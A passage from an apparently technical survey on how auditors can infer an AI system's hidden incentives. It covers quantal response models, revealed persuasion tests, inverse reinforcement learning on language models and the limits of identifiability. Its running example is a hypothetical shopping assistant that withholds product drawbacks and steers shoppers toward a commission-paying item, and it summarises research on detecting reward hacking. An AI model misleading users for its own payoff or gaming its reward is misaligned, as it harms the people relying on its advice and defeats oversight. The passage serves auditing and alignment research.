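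An evaluator can use the same logic to estimate how a sender values messages it seldom sends. Suppose the assistant, without a commission, withholds the drawback in 200 of 1,000 conversations and denies it in one. The estimated payoff from denying is then ln(200/1) = 5.3 lower than the payoff from withholding, which is itself 1.39 lower than the payoff from disclosing. An estimate based on a single denial is very rough. If there were no denials, the evaluator could conclude only that the true rate was probably below 0.3%, which would put the gap between withholding and denying at 4.2 or more.

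#### Rationality and the scale of the payoff

The frequencies never reveal λ itself. All three rows below produce exactly 70 and 20 omissions per 100 conversations:

| λ | *w* | *k* | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.9 | 22.3 | Erratic choice, high stakes |
| 1 | 1.39 | 2.23 | In between |
| 10 | 0.139 | 0.223 | Precise choice, low stakes |

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) shows that this ambiguity affects any method based on logit quantal response when λ is unknown. The paper resolves it by fixing the overall size of the payoff weights by convention. In the commission example, setting *w* = 1 gives *k* = 1.61 and λ = 1.39. If the chosen size is wrong, the estimate of λ is wrong in proportion but the relative weights are unaffected, as the paper confirms in simulations with sizes that were off by up to a factor of ten. The remedy fails if the sender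 uses all messages equally often, because then either the payoffs do not differ or the sender does not respond to them.

An evaluator should therefore compare two assistants by *k*/*w*. An assistant with twice the λ*k* of another may put twice as much weight on the commission, or it may have the same payoff and choose less erratically.

In language models, the counterpart to this noise is random sampling. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible token a score, then draws one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that this rule is exactly the logit model when the whole choice is a single token, such as "A" or "B". If the assistant in the example made its decision in one token,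 halving the temperature would double the log-odds. The assistant would then withhold in about 84% of conversations with a commission and 6% without one, and *k*/*w* would still be 1.61.

Even an evaluator who knows the temperature cannot determine the payoff's scale without knowing how many points of score correspond to one unit of payoff. The logit formula is also only an approximation for whole messages, because a normal reply contains hundreds of tokens, sampled one at a time.

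#### Does the formula fit language models?

The logit formula implies that the relative frequency of two messages does not depend on which other messages are available. Buchanan and Foster tested 12 language models on choices between investments and found that this often fails. Adding a plainly worse third option, or moving an option to a different place in the list, could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two, though the order of preference was fairly stable. In the commission example, *k*/*w* measures the strength of a preference, so a ratio estimated when the assistant must choose between two scripted replies may not hold when it writes freely.

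A payoff model should also predict choices better than a plain average does. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, had language models play a bluffing game. Each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and can challenge the other player's claim. Bluffing rates ranged from 11% to 73% across models. Each language model's average bluffing rate predicted choices left out of the fitting at least as well as any equilibrium or quantal response model the researchers tried.

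Bluffing rates could also depend on the wording of the task. A change in framing raised GPT-4o-mini's rate from 8% to about 66%, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59%. Pechon-Elkins and Chun therefore treat a fitted λ as a summary of behaviour under particular conditions rather than a measure of rationality. Faulty data can also distort λ. In the first version of their study, a length limit caused some models to return empty answers, which the software silently replaced with fixed moves.

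### Does any persuading sender fit?

Jeffrey Mensch's *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* gives a test that does not need the messages. The evaluator must know how common each state is, what receivers want, and how often they take each action in each state. From this the evaluator calculates a *revealed posterior* for each action, which is the probability of each state among the receivers who took it. For the assistant that steers half of the A-suited shoppers to B, the revealed posterior for buying B is, as before, a 57% chance that B is the better pair. For buying A, it is 0%.

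The question is whether any sender payoff could explain the data. To exclude a sender that is indifferent to everything, Mensch requires that persuasion make the sender strictly better off than leaving receivers with their *prior*, the belief they start with. The two axioms that the data must satisfy are:

- **No Improving Action Switches.** Each action is the best one for a receiver who holds its revealed posterior. Buying B at 57% passes.
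- **No Balanced Prior/Outer Point Signals.** There is no way to rearrange receivers' beliefs that keeps every action equally common in every state, keeps the beliefs consistent with the prior, and leaves some receivers at the prior when none were there before. With several menus of actions, the frequencies need only stay the same on average across menus.

Mensch illustrates the second axiom with two equally likely states. The receiver has four actions, and the best one depends on the probability of the second state. Action *a* is best below 0.2, *b* from 0.2 to 0.6, *c* from 0.6 to 0.8, and *d* above 0.8. The revealed posteriors are 0.4 and 0.8. Receivers' beliefs must average to the prior of 0.5, so out of 1,000 receivers, 750 hold the belief 0.4 and choose *b*, while 250 hold the belief 0.8 and choose *c*, which is as good as *d* at that belief.

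The sender could have divided the 750 differently, leaving 250 with a belief of 0.2 and 500 with a belief of 0.5. All 750 would still choose *b*, and the second state would still hold for 300 of them (250 × 0.2 + 500 × 0.5). Every combination of action and state would be as common as before, so the sender's payoff would be the same.

But 500 receivers would now be at the prior, as if nobody had tried to persuade them. If persuasion benefits the sender, it could gain by applying its original policy to those 500, so the original policy was not the best available, whatever the sender's payoffs. In Mensch's illustration, the sender gets an average of 0.5 per receiver from the original policy and 0.2 from each receiver left at the prior. Applying that policy to the 500 as well would raise the overall average to 0.65. The best possible policy, which leaves half of the receivers with a belief of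 0.2 and half with a belief of 0.8, would give an average of 0.8.

When there is only one menu of actions, informed receivers can violate the second axiom only by taking their default action, the one they would take without any information, at a belief that the sender could have moved further from the prior without changing the action. In the example, the default is *b*, and the sender could have moved the belief from 0.4 to 0.2. In the headphone shop, the default is A, because it suits 60% of shoppers.

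Mensch also gives a stricter test for a sender that cares only about which action the receiver takes, whatever the state. A pure commission payoff is of this kind. Applied to 1,000 shoppers, of whom B suits 400, the two tests give these results:

| Assistant | Sales of B | Fits some sender that gains from persuasion? | Fits a sender that cares only which pair sells? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, without mistakes | 400 | Yes | No |
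| Honest, but sends 20 B-suited shoppers to A | 380 | No | No |
| Steers half of the A-suited shoppers to B | 700 | Yes | No |
| Steers two-thirds of them to B | 800 | Yes | Yes |

The honest assistant passes the general test because "persuasion" here includes informing people, and a sender that shares the shoppers' interests gains from informing them. Passing is therefore not evidence of misalignment. Failing does not rule out misalignment either, because the test assumes that the sender optimises exactly, and 20 mistakes are enough to fail it.

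The stricter test is more informative. It rules out a pure commission payoff for the assistant that steers half of the A-suited shoppers, because such a sender could have sold 700 pairs of B while leaving 125 shoppers' beliefs at the prior, and then sold more by persuading those shoppers. A mixed payoff does fit, but if it is again 1 for a suitable purchase plus *c* for any sale of B, *c* must be exactly 1, as in the feasible set.

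Adding menus makes the test stricter, since choices that pass separately can fail together. Mensch shows that the evaluator can run the test as a linear program, although the number of beliefs to check can grow very quickly with the number of states. Data that pass the test only partly determine the payoff. Any payoff that fits the data will still fit if it is multiplied by a positive number or if an amount that depends only on the state is added to it. If receivers never take some action, the sender's payoff from that action could be arbitrarily low.

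Receivers can also become informed without a sender, by choosing what to look up. The data with beliefs of 0.4 and 0.8 fit no persuading sender, but they do fit a receiver who finds information costly. Mensch constructs the opposite case too, in which receivers are fully informed when little is at stake and uninformed when more is. People who gathered their own information at the same cost in both situations would not behave like that, but a sender might want them informed only when little is at stake. An evaluator who found shoppers well informed about cheap cables and badly informed about expensive headphones would therefore have some reason to look for a sender.

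## How can inverse reinforcement learning recover an objective from a language model's text?

In inverse reinforcement learning, the payoff is called a *reward*, and an agent's rule for choosing what to do is called a *policy*. A language model's policy is the probability it assigns to each possible reply to a prompt. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize a given reward, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from the policy, or from a sample of its choices. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the task as learning a reward together with a policy that is optimal under it.

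An evaluator could instead train a second model to imitate the headphone assistant. The copy would recommend B as often as the original does, but it would not reliably show what the original would do if the shop moved its commission to A. With a recovered reward, the evaluator could at least make a prediction.

Inverse reinforcement learning also differs from solving a game because it treats the receiver as part of the *environment*, which is everything that reacts to the agent's choices. The evaluator needs to know how shoppers react to each message, but not what they want or what they believe about the assistant. For example, in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, Zeng and colleagues (2026) train a program to solicit donations over ten turns. The person it talks to, real or simulated, is part of the environment, and the reward is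 based on agreements and donations, minus a penalty if the person changes their mind.

This simplification suits an audience that takes messages at face value, but it works less well when the audience adapts. If shoppers heard about the commission and began to discount the assistant's advice, their past reactions would no longer predict new ones.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) treats each token as an action whose only effect is to add that token to the text. For a single reply, the reward is therefore the only unknown part of the decision problem.

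### The log ratio

A model that pursued a reward without restraint might end up writing strange text that happened to score well. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, which is the model as it was before this training. For a prompt *x*, training maximises the average over replies *y* of

r(*x*, *y*) − β ln[π(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*)]

where r is the reward, π is the probability under the model in training and π_ref is the probability under the reference model. The number β sets the price of moving away. Averaged over the model's replies, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

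Suppose training has reached the best possible policy. Shifting a little probability from one reply to another then cannot improve the average. The effect of such a shift is proportional to the difference between the two replies' values of the expression above, so the expression must have the same value for every reply to that prompt. Calling this value C(*x*) and rearranging gives

r(*x*, *y*) = β ln[π(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*)] + C(*x*)

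The reward is β times the log ratio of the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) made this relation well known by using it to train models on people's preferences without a separate reward model. An evaluator can use the relation to recover a reward from the two models' probabilities.

Suppose the reference model mentions a drawback of the headphones with probability 0.5, and the studied model does so with probability 0.2. Then:

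- Mentioning it has a reward of β ln(0.2/0.5) + C = −0.92β + C.
- Leaving it out has a reward of β ln(0.8/0.5) + C = 0.47β + C.

C cancels when we subtract, so mentioning the drawback costs 1.39β relative to leaving it out.

The answer depends heavily on the reference model. If the studied model always mentions the drawback 20% of the time, the implied cost varies as follows:

| Reference model mentions the drawback | Implied cost of mentioning it |
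|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 0 |
| 50% | 1.39β |
| 80% | 2.77β |

The comparison removes any habit that the two models share, such as listing pros and cons. In the earlier commission example, the assistant withheld a drawback 20% of the time without a commission and 70% with one. If the assistant without a commission is the reference, the inferred reward for withholding is 2.23β, which matches the earlier estimate of λ*k* when β = 1/λ. The evaluator no longer has to explain why the assistant mentions the drawback 80% of the time without a commission.

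The same subtraction can hide a bias. If the reference model already favoured B and the new training did not change that, the log ratio would show no reward for favouring B.

β itself is usually unknown to outsiders, so the reward has the same problem of scale as the payoffs in the logit model. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) points out that multiplying the reward and β by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. Ratios of reward differences within one model, like *k*/*w* earlier, do not depend on β.

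The relation also produces a reward for any two models that can give the same replies, even if nobody trained either model on that reward. Training may have stopped early, or the difference may come from a system prompt. In these cases, the recovered reward describes how the two models differ, and the evaluator needs other evidence to call it an objective.

### What outsiders can and cannot measure

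The most direct method requires the probability of each reply under both models. An evaluator who can run both models can calculate these probabilities by multiplying the probabilities of each reply's tokens. Otherwise the evaluator has to sample replies, sort them into groups, such as those that mention the drawback and those that do not, and compare each group's frequency under the two models. This gives a kind of average reward for each group, with extra weight on its best-rewarded replies.

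A 95% confidence interval for the cost in the example would run from 1.19β to 1.58β with 1,000 replies from each model, and from 0.76β to 2.01β with 100 from each.

The reference model is harder to get. Some developers publish a model before and after its final training, but a shop has little reason to publish the version of its assistant from before the commission. An outsider could instead use the same assistant's conversations about products that pay no commission, although those products may also have fewer drawbacks to mention. A public model from another developer would be a worse substitute, because the log ratio would include every difference in style and training between the two models.

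### Maximum-entropy fitting

An evaluator with replies from only one model can fit a reward by maximum entropy, which starts from features of the replies. Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models*, set out the procedure for language models. In outline, it works like this:

1. Choose features that describe a reply, such as whether it mentions a drawback and whether it recommends B.
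2. Average each feature over the observed replies. If 200 of 1,000 replies mention the drawback, that feature averages 0.2.
3. Look for the most evenly spread distribution of replies that has the same averages. It gives each reply a probability proportional to exp(θ · Φ), where Φ is the reply's list of features and θ is a list of weights. The weighted sum θ · Φ is the reward.
4. Start from any weights and work out the feature averages they imply.
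5. Raise each weight if the observed average is above the implied one and lower it if the observed average is below, in proportion to the gap.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the averages match.

Suppose the only feature is whether a reply mentions the drawback, and there are two possible replies, one that mentions it and one that doesn't. A weight of 0 implies that the assistant mentions the drawback half the time. The observed average is 0.2, so the gap is −0.3. If each adjustment is four times the gap, the weight moves from 0 to −1.2, then to −1.33 and −1.37, and settles at −1.39, where the implied average equals the observed 0.2.

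Nobody can list every possible text reply to compute the implied averages, so Qian and colleagues train a second language model to earn the current reward and use its replies as the sample. They alternate between updating the reward, which raises the score of the observed replies relative to the second model's, and training the second model, which brings its replies closer to the observed ones. The safety reward they recovered from one model's replies also applied to models from other families, so recovered rewards can help attackers as well as auditors.

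The weight of −1.39 matches the log-ratio example because plain maximum entropy assigns the two replies equal probability before any reward, as the 50% reference model did. Equal probabilities are a poor starting point for natural language, since fluent replies are much more common than gibberish for reasons unrelated to commissions. An evaluator with a reference model can start from its probabilities instead, by making each reply's probability proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β). This is the log-ratio relation solved for the studied model's probability.

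The choice of features limits what the method can find. If the only feature is whether the reply mentions the drawback, the evaluator will miss a reward for describing B more warmly. Many studies use a language model's internal representation of the text, a long list of numbers that captures a great deal but is hard to interpret. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) instead uses a small set of features of the whole response, which makes the learned reward readable, although its method was built to train models rather than audit them. The features can also come from a theory of conversation. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses one to estimate how much weight models put on informing a listener, pleasing them and managing appearances.

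### Tests with a known reward

Researchers test these methods by training a model on a known reward, recovering a reward from the model's text, and comparing the two.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) recovered reward functions from two small language models, of 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained each model to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then paired non-toxic text from the trained model with toxic text from the original and fitted a reward function to score the non-toxic text higher by a set margin. The fitting method penalized a pair in the wrong order more than it credited a pair in the right order. On 500 held-out sentences, half of them toxic, the recovered reward functions classified 84% correctly for the smaller model and 89% for the larger.

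The recovered rewards recognised toxicity slightly better than the original classifier. The method had therefore learned to recognise toxicity, but it had not necessarily reproduced the reward used in training, because a faithful copy would also reproduce that reward's mistakes. The researchers had also chosen toxic and non-toxic examples for the method to compare, and an evaluator who did not know what the training was for would not know which examples to choose.

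A second round of training used the recovered rewards in place of the original. The smaller model produced toxic text on 12.4% of test prompts at first, 6.7% after training with the original reward, and 6.2% after training with the recovered one. The larger model's rate fell only slightly, from 23.7% to about 22%, with either reward.

Joselowitz and colleagues also saved a reward function after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of these functions classified about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic sentences while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Examining only one recovered function can therefore make the inferred objective seem more certain than it is.

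#### Measuring the uncertainty

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) estimates a probability distribution over rewards. The starting distribution doesn't favor any feature. The method then compares the trained model's reply to a prompt with the original model's reply to the same prompt. It assumes that the larger the reward gap between the two replies, the more likely the trained model's reply is to be the better-rewarded one. It updates the distribution once for each of five batches of these pairs, starting each time from the previous result.

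On a toxicity task, the average recovered reward ranked 75% of pairs correctly for a model with 1 billion parameters and 77% for one with 8 billion. On a task that rewarded helpfulness, it ranked about 73% correctly for both. Random guessing would rank 50% correctly. The helpfulness task is probably closer to auditing a shopping assistant, since a few words are often enough to identify toxic text.

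After five batches, the distribution over rewards was far narrower than after a single round of fitting, but accuracy was no better (75% against 76%). A narrow distribution means that few rewards *of the assumed form* fit the data well. Bou and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed text features. If that assumption is wrong, more data can narrow the distribution around a wrong reward.

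Retraining showed a difference between the rewards that the accuracy figures had not shown. When the researchers trained the original 1-billion-parameter model on the reward from the first batch, it avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Rewards from later batches produced fluent, relevant text and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. An auditor with enough access could run the same check on a suspected commission reward by training a neutral assistant on it and seeing whether that assistant behaves like the suspect one.

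Uncertainty about the reward can also flag text that the reward does not cover. The researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to identify the affected replies. They scored each signal by the chance that it would rank a random affected reply above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A toxicity score reached only about 0.55 to 0.58, while the uncertainty reached 0.86 to 0.88. In related work on toxicity, *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) focuses the fitting on pairs that the current reward misranks or can barely separate, and reports better recovery than earlier methods.

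#### Finding a flaw in the reward

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way the reward's designers did not intend, for example by padding an answer because the reward favours length. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to detect reward hacking by recovering the reward and breaking it into components.

To estimate the log ratio, the recovery method trains a neural network on sets of five replies to the same prompt, one from the trained model and four from the reference model. The network learns to give the trained model's reply the highest score. The method needs samples from both models but not their probabilities.

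The drawback example shows why this works. Take one reply from each model, and suppose that one of them mentions the drawback and the other does not. The chance that the studied model wrote the one without the drawback is

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

The log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, the same reward difference as before in units of β. A network that guesses as well as possible has therefore learned the log ratio. All the candidates answer the same prompt, so C(*x*) cancels and cannot be recovered from the game.

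Beigi and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on five different known rewards. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. The two rewards agreed on 84% to 88% of pairs. The researchers then trained new models on the recovered rewards. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the new models' replies to the originals' in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

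The results are based on 50,000 pairs of replies. In one test, the correlation was 0.79 with 5,000 pairs and 0.89 with 50,000, and adding more data beyond that barely helped. Even 5,000 pairs is a lot to collect from a commercial assistant, though a regulator with the power to demand access could do it.

To find the flaws, Beigi and colleagues split the recovered reward into thousands of small features that each add to or subtract from the score. They flagged features whose contribution to the scores of replies already known to be hacked was more than two standard deviations above normal. For a reward that favoured length, they found 22 such features, which involved wordiness, repetition, needless caveats and padding.

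The flagged features then served as a detector for three kinds of reward hacking. The detector ranked a hacked reply above a normal one with probability 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the reward used in training. A simple rule based on length scored 0.79 on the length problem, but the rules for the other two problems scored only 0.58 and 0.63.

The detector needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hacking it is meant to detect. To use it on a shopping assistant, someone would first have to find at least a hundred recommendations that had gone wrong because of the commission. The detector would therefore be more useful for measuring the extent of a known problem than for discovering an unsuspected one.

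The evaluator also had a reference model in all these experiments, and none involved a commission or an attempt to change a listener's decision.

### From single replies to conversations

No study appears to have recovered a persuader's reward from multi-turn conversations. Bou and colleagues treat each prompt and reply as a complete episode, with replies of about 20 tokens, and Beigi and colleagues compare single responses. Persuasion often takes more than one reply, which changes the mathematics of inferring the reward.

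*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) extends the log-ratio relation to several turns. At each turn, the log ratio reveals a message's *long-run value*, which is the expected reward for the whole conversation once the message is sent, minus the penalty for any later departures from the reference model. The term that cancels now depends on the conversation so far, so the evaluator can compare only messages that the assistant might have sent at the same point in the same conversation.

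Li's shopping assistant recommended the sponsored product 70% of the time after a leading question and 40% after a neutral one. Suppose shoppers buy what the assistant recommends, each sale of the sponsored product gives a reward of 2β, and a reference model asks each question half the time. The leading question then has an expected reward of 0.7 × 2β = 1.4β, and the neutral one 0.4 × 2β = 0.8β, so the trained assistant would ask the leading question about 65% of the time.

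An evaluator who saw that change would correctly calculate that the leading question is worth 0.6β more than the neutral one. But the assistant gets no reward for the question itself. To find the 2β that a sale is worth, the evaluator must divide 0.6β by the question's effect on sales, here 30 percentage points, as with *k* in the commission example. This requires data on how shoppers respond, which single-reply methods don't use.

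Once the shopper has answered the leading question, the reference model might recommend the sponsored product as often as the trained assistant does. The log ratio for the recommendation would then be zero, and an audit of recommendations alone would miss the incentive.

The sum of the log ratios over a whole conversation does not equal its reward either. Xiong and colleagues show that the reward also includes a term for luck, which is the difference between how the other party responded and how the model could have expected them to respond. In the example, the sum is 1.4β for every conversation that begins with the leading question, but the true reward is 2β if the shopper buys the sponsored product and 0 if not. The missing term is therefore 0.6β or −1.4β. It averages out to zero, but omitting it makes comparisons of individual conversations unreliable.

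In the mathematics problems that Xiong and colleagues study, the other party is a program that runs code and always returns the same output for the same input, so the luck term disappears. They note that the term remains when a human or another language model replies. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) also shows that the constant that cancels between two single replies no longer cancels directly between conversations of different lengths. A persuader that keeps talking until the listener gives in would produce conversations of different lengths.

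People who train persuaders face a similar problem, except that they choose the reward instead of inferring it. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) rewards each turn by how much it changes the listener's beliefs, because a final yes or no does not show whether skill or chance produced it. The listener is a language model whose internal probabilities the trainer can read. An evaluator of real conversations would have to ask people what they believed after each message, or infer it from their replies.

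*ToMAP* (2025) trains a persuader one turn at a time because its researchers found it difficult to optimise over whole conversations. Its reward is mainly the listener's change in attitude after each turn, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. That would make it a good test case for inverse reinforcement learning, since the researchers know the true reward and have both the trained persuader and the reference model. An evaluator could try to recover the reward for changing the listener's mind from the two models' transcripts, then compare the result with the true reward.

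## Why can different incentives produce the same messages?

Suppose an evaluator had every message the headphone assistant would ever send, the true state behind each one and every shopper's reaction. Several payoffs could still fit the data, even if nobody had designed the assistant to imitate an honest one. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) describe two causes of this problem for agents that always act optimally. *Representational* unidentifiability arises because different numbers can represent the same preferences, and no observation can remove it. *Experimental* unidentifiability arises when payoffs that represent different preferences favour the same behaviour in the situations observed so far. An evaluator of a real assistant must also account for how well the assistant pursues its payoff and what it believes.

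### Constant payoffs and changes of unit

If an assistant's payoff is zero everywhere, it is indifferent to what shoppers buy. Such a payoff satisfies the inequalities that Ng and Russell derived for inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, and those of inverse game theory. More data does not help, and Amin and Singh point out that no method can be guaranteed to recognise an indifferent agent. An indifferent assistant might happen to recommend B to everyone, just as a commission-driven one would, so a method that correctly labelled the first would mislabel the second.

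This problem disappears if the sender chooses imperfectly. Under the logit model, an indifferent sender uses all its messages equally often, so a 70–30 split across a thousand conversations rules out indifference.

Changes of unit are harder to escape but do less damage. As with the payoffs inferred earlier, a different scale or an equal amount added to every outcome fits the data just as well, and Amin and Singh treat all these versions as a single payoff. To write it in a standard form, they subtract the lowest value and divide by the range. Take the payoff of 1 for a suitable purchase plus 0.3 for any sale of B:

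| Outcome | Original payoff | Standard form |
|---|---|---|
| B-suited shopper buys B | 1.3 | 1 |
| A-suited shopper buys A | 1 | 0.77 |
| A-suited shopper buys B | 0.3 | 0.23 |
| B-suited shopper buys A | 0 | 0 |

The commission still counts for 0.3 times as much as suitability.

### Payoffs that agree in every conversation observed

Suppose the assistant always asks new customers what they will use the headphones for. It might ask because its payoff depends on suitable purchases and the answer improves its advice, or because its payoff depends on how long people stay on the site and the question prolongs the conversation. We can't tell which payoff it has from a log that contains only new customers. A shopper who had already explained everything would reveal the difference, since only the second payoff would give the assistant a reason to ask another question. Amin and Singh prove that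 well-chosen new situations can eliminate this kind of ambiguity completely.

A payoff can also shift between the steps of a conversation without changing what the assistant does. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain this as raising the reward in the current period and lowering it in the next. One assistant might receive 1 for each sale. Another might receive 0.5 when a shopper becomes interested, 0.5 more if that shopper buys, and −0.5 if that shopper leaves:

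| Conversation | 1 per sale | With points for interest |
|---|---|---|
| Shopper becomes interested, then buys | 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| Shopper becomes interested, then leaves | 0 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| Shopper never becomes interested and leaves | 0 | 0 |

The second payoff looks like that of an assistant that enjoys exciting people, but the totals are the same in every conversation. In general, if Φ assigns a number to each stage of a conversation, an evaluator cannot distinguish a reward R from

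R′ = R + γΦ(next stage) − Φ(current stage)

where γ, the *discount factor*, is the weight on a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. In the table γ is 1, and Φ is 0.5 while a shopper is interested and 0 otherwise.

### Competence

An assistant that sends people to the wrong headphones may be working for the commission, or it may be bad at choosing headphones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can never settle such a question. They describe an agent by a payoff and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the payoff into behaviour and so includes all the agent's skill and all its mistakes. Suppose the assistant recommends B to everyone. Each of these pairs would produce exactly that:

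| What the assistant wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Sales of B | Picks the message that best serves its aim |
| As few sales of B as possible | Picks the message that worst serves its aim |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed rule to recommend B |
| To send exactly the messages it does send | Picks the message that best serves its aim |

Any payoff fits the data if the evaluator can assume any planner, because one possible planner ignores the payoff and always produces the observed behaviour.

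When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair, meaning an aim and a way of choosing, by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Every pair that fits can be run to generate the behaviour, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour. The pairs in the last two rows of the table can be described by adding a few lines of code to a description of the behaviour, so they are close to the simplest possible. The second row reverses both the aim and the way of choosing in the first, which also adds only a few lines. A preference for simplicity therefore cannot reliably distinguish an assistant that aims to sell B from one that has the opposite aim and always chooses wrongly.

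Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the account a sensible person would give is probably more complex than the empty ones, because it must specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include the size of this effect for each person and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

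This last step is open to challenge, and the paper presents it as a conjecture. An explanation can contain more information than the behaviour without needing a longer program. If the behaviour arose from a payoff and a planner, describing them may be the shortest way to generate it. The laws of physics also contain more information than the record of past events, since they cover what would have happened otherwise, and physicists still prefer simple laws. But this objection gives little reason to reject the reversed pair, because two changes of sign barely affect a program's length, and which version is shorter can depend on the programming language.

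#### Assumptions that restore the inference

People often agree when they judge one another's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that these assumptions do not come from observation alone.

The assumptions needed to infer an agent's incentives can be fairly modest. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would not conclude that the student wanted to lose sleep and then fail. Shah and colleagues assume that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks. That alone does not exclude the reversed pair, in which the agent has the opposite goal and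 plans to fail at it, so they also assume either that the agent is close to optimal or that the observer knows what it is pursuing in some of the tasks.

The headphone assistant illustrates the second option. Suppose it is tested with no commission and told to find the more suitable pair. It sends 5% of A-suited shoppers to B and 5% of B-suited shoppers to A. With a commission on B, it sends 50% of A-suited shoppers to B and still sends 5% of B-suited shoppers to A. If it is as competent as before, mistakes account for only 5 of the 50 percentage points.

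This proved difficult in practice. Shah and colleagues simulated agents that had known biases and moved around a grid, then trained a neural network to learn how each agent planned. Learning the planner could give better inferences than assuming the wrong bias. But the network only approximated a planner, which lost far more accuracy than learning the bias gained. The researchers recommend combining learning from data with existing knowledge of particular biases.

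The preferences inferred from someone's choices can depend heavily on which biases we assume they have. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, consider someone who eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. Under a standard model, these choices imply a preference for doughnuts. If the model allows for temptation, the probability that the person prefers the café is 0.59, because passing close to a doughnut shop can derail a plan to eat at the café.

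An agent's irrationality is an obstacle to inferring its payoff when the evaluator doesn't know the form of the irrationality, but can help when the evaluator does. *Human irrationality* (2021) proves that in some cases a certain kind of irrational behaviour completely reveals a payoff about which perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing.

### Knowledge

In another example from Evans and colleagues, someone walks toward a noodle shop that is closed. The walk suggests that the person likes noodles only if they think the shop is open. If they know it is closed, the walk must have some other explanation. Evans and colleagues therefore infer preferences and beliefs together. This yields a range of combinations, in which a stronger belief that the shop is open goes with a stronger preference for it.

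A dialogue agent's beliefs raise the same difficulty, because an honest sender with mistaken beliefs can look just like a biased one. Suppose the assistant rates products from 0 to 1 and its reports average 0.62. If shoppers take the ratings at face value, an assistant that wants their estimates to be too high by *b* will add *b* to what it believes. So

average report = average true quality + average error in belief + *b*

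and the evaluator has one equation with three unknowns:

| Assistant | True quality | Error in belief | Bias *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed and biased | 0.50 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Mistaken and honest | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Well informed and honest | 0.62 | 0 | 0 |
| A little of each | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

If an independent laboratory measured the products' true quality and found that it averaged 0.50, the evaluator could rule out the last two rows but could not decide between the first two. Matching each report to its product would not help if the assistant overrated every product by 0.12, because the assistants in the first two rows would then give identical reports in every state.

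An assistant with no stake in the sale could plausibly overrate all headphones if it had learned about them largely from manufacturers' descriptions. If B's manufacturer had filled the web with flattering reviews, an honest assistant that relied on them would overrate B in particular, as would an assistant that earned a commission on B.

### What each behavioural model leaves open

Every inference method needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how payoffs lead to behaviour. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly which payoffs are indistinguishable under the three most common models. For each model, they group payoffs that would lead to the same policy. Even unlimited data can't narrow the payoff down further than its group.

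The first and simplest model assumes the sender always acts optimally. The second, Boltzmann rationality, applies the logit formula to each action's long-run value. The third assumes the sender maximises its reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable. This bonus is equivalent to the KL penalty with a reference model that gives every reply the same probability.

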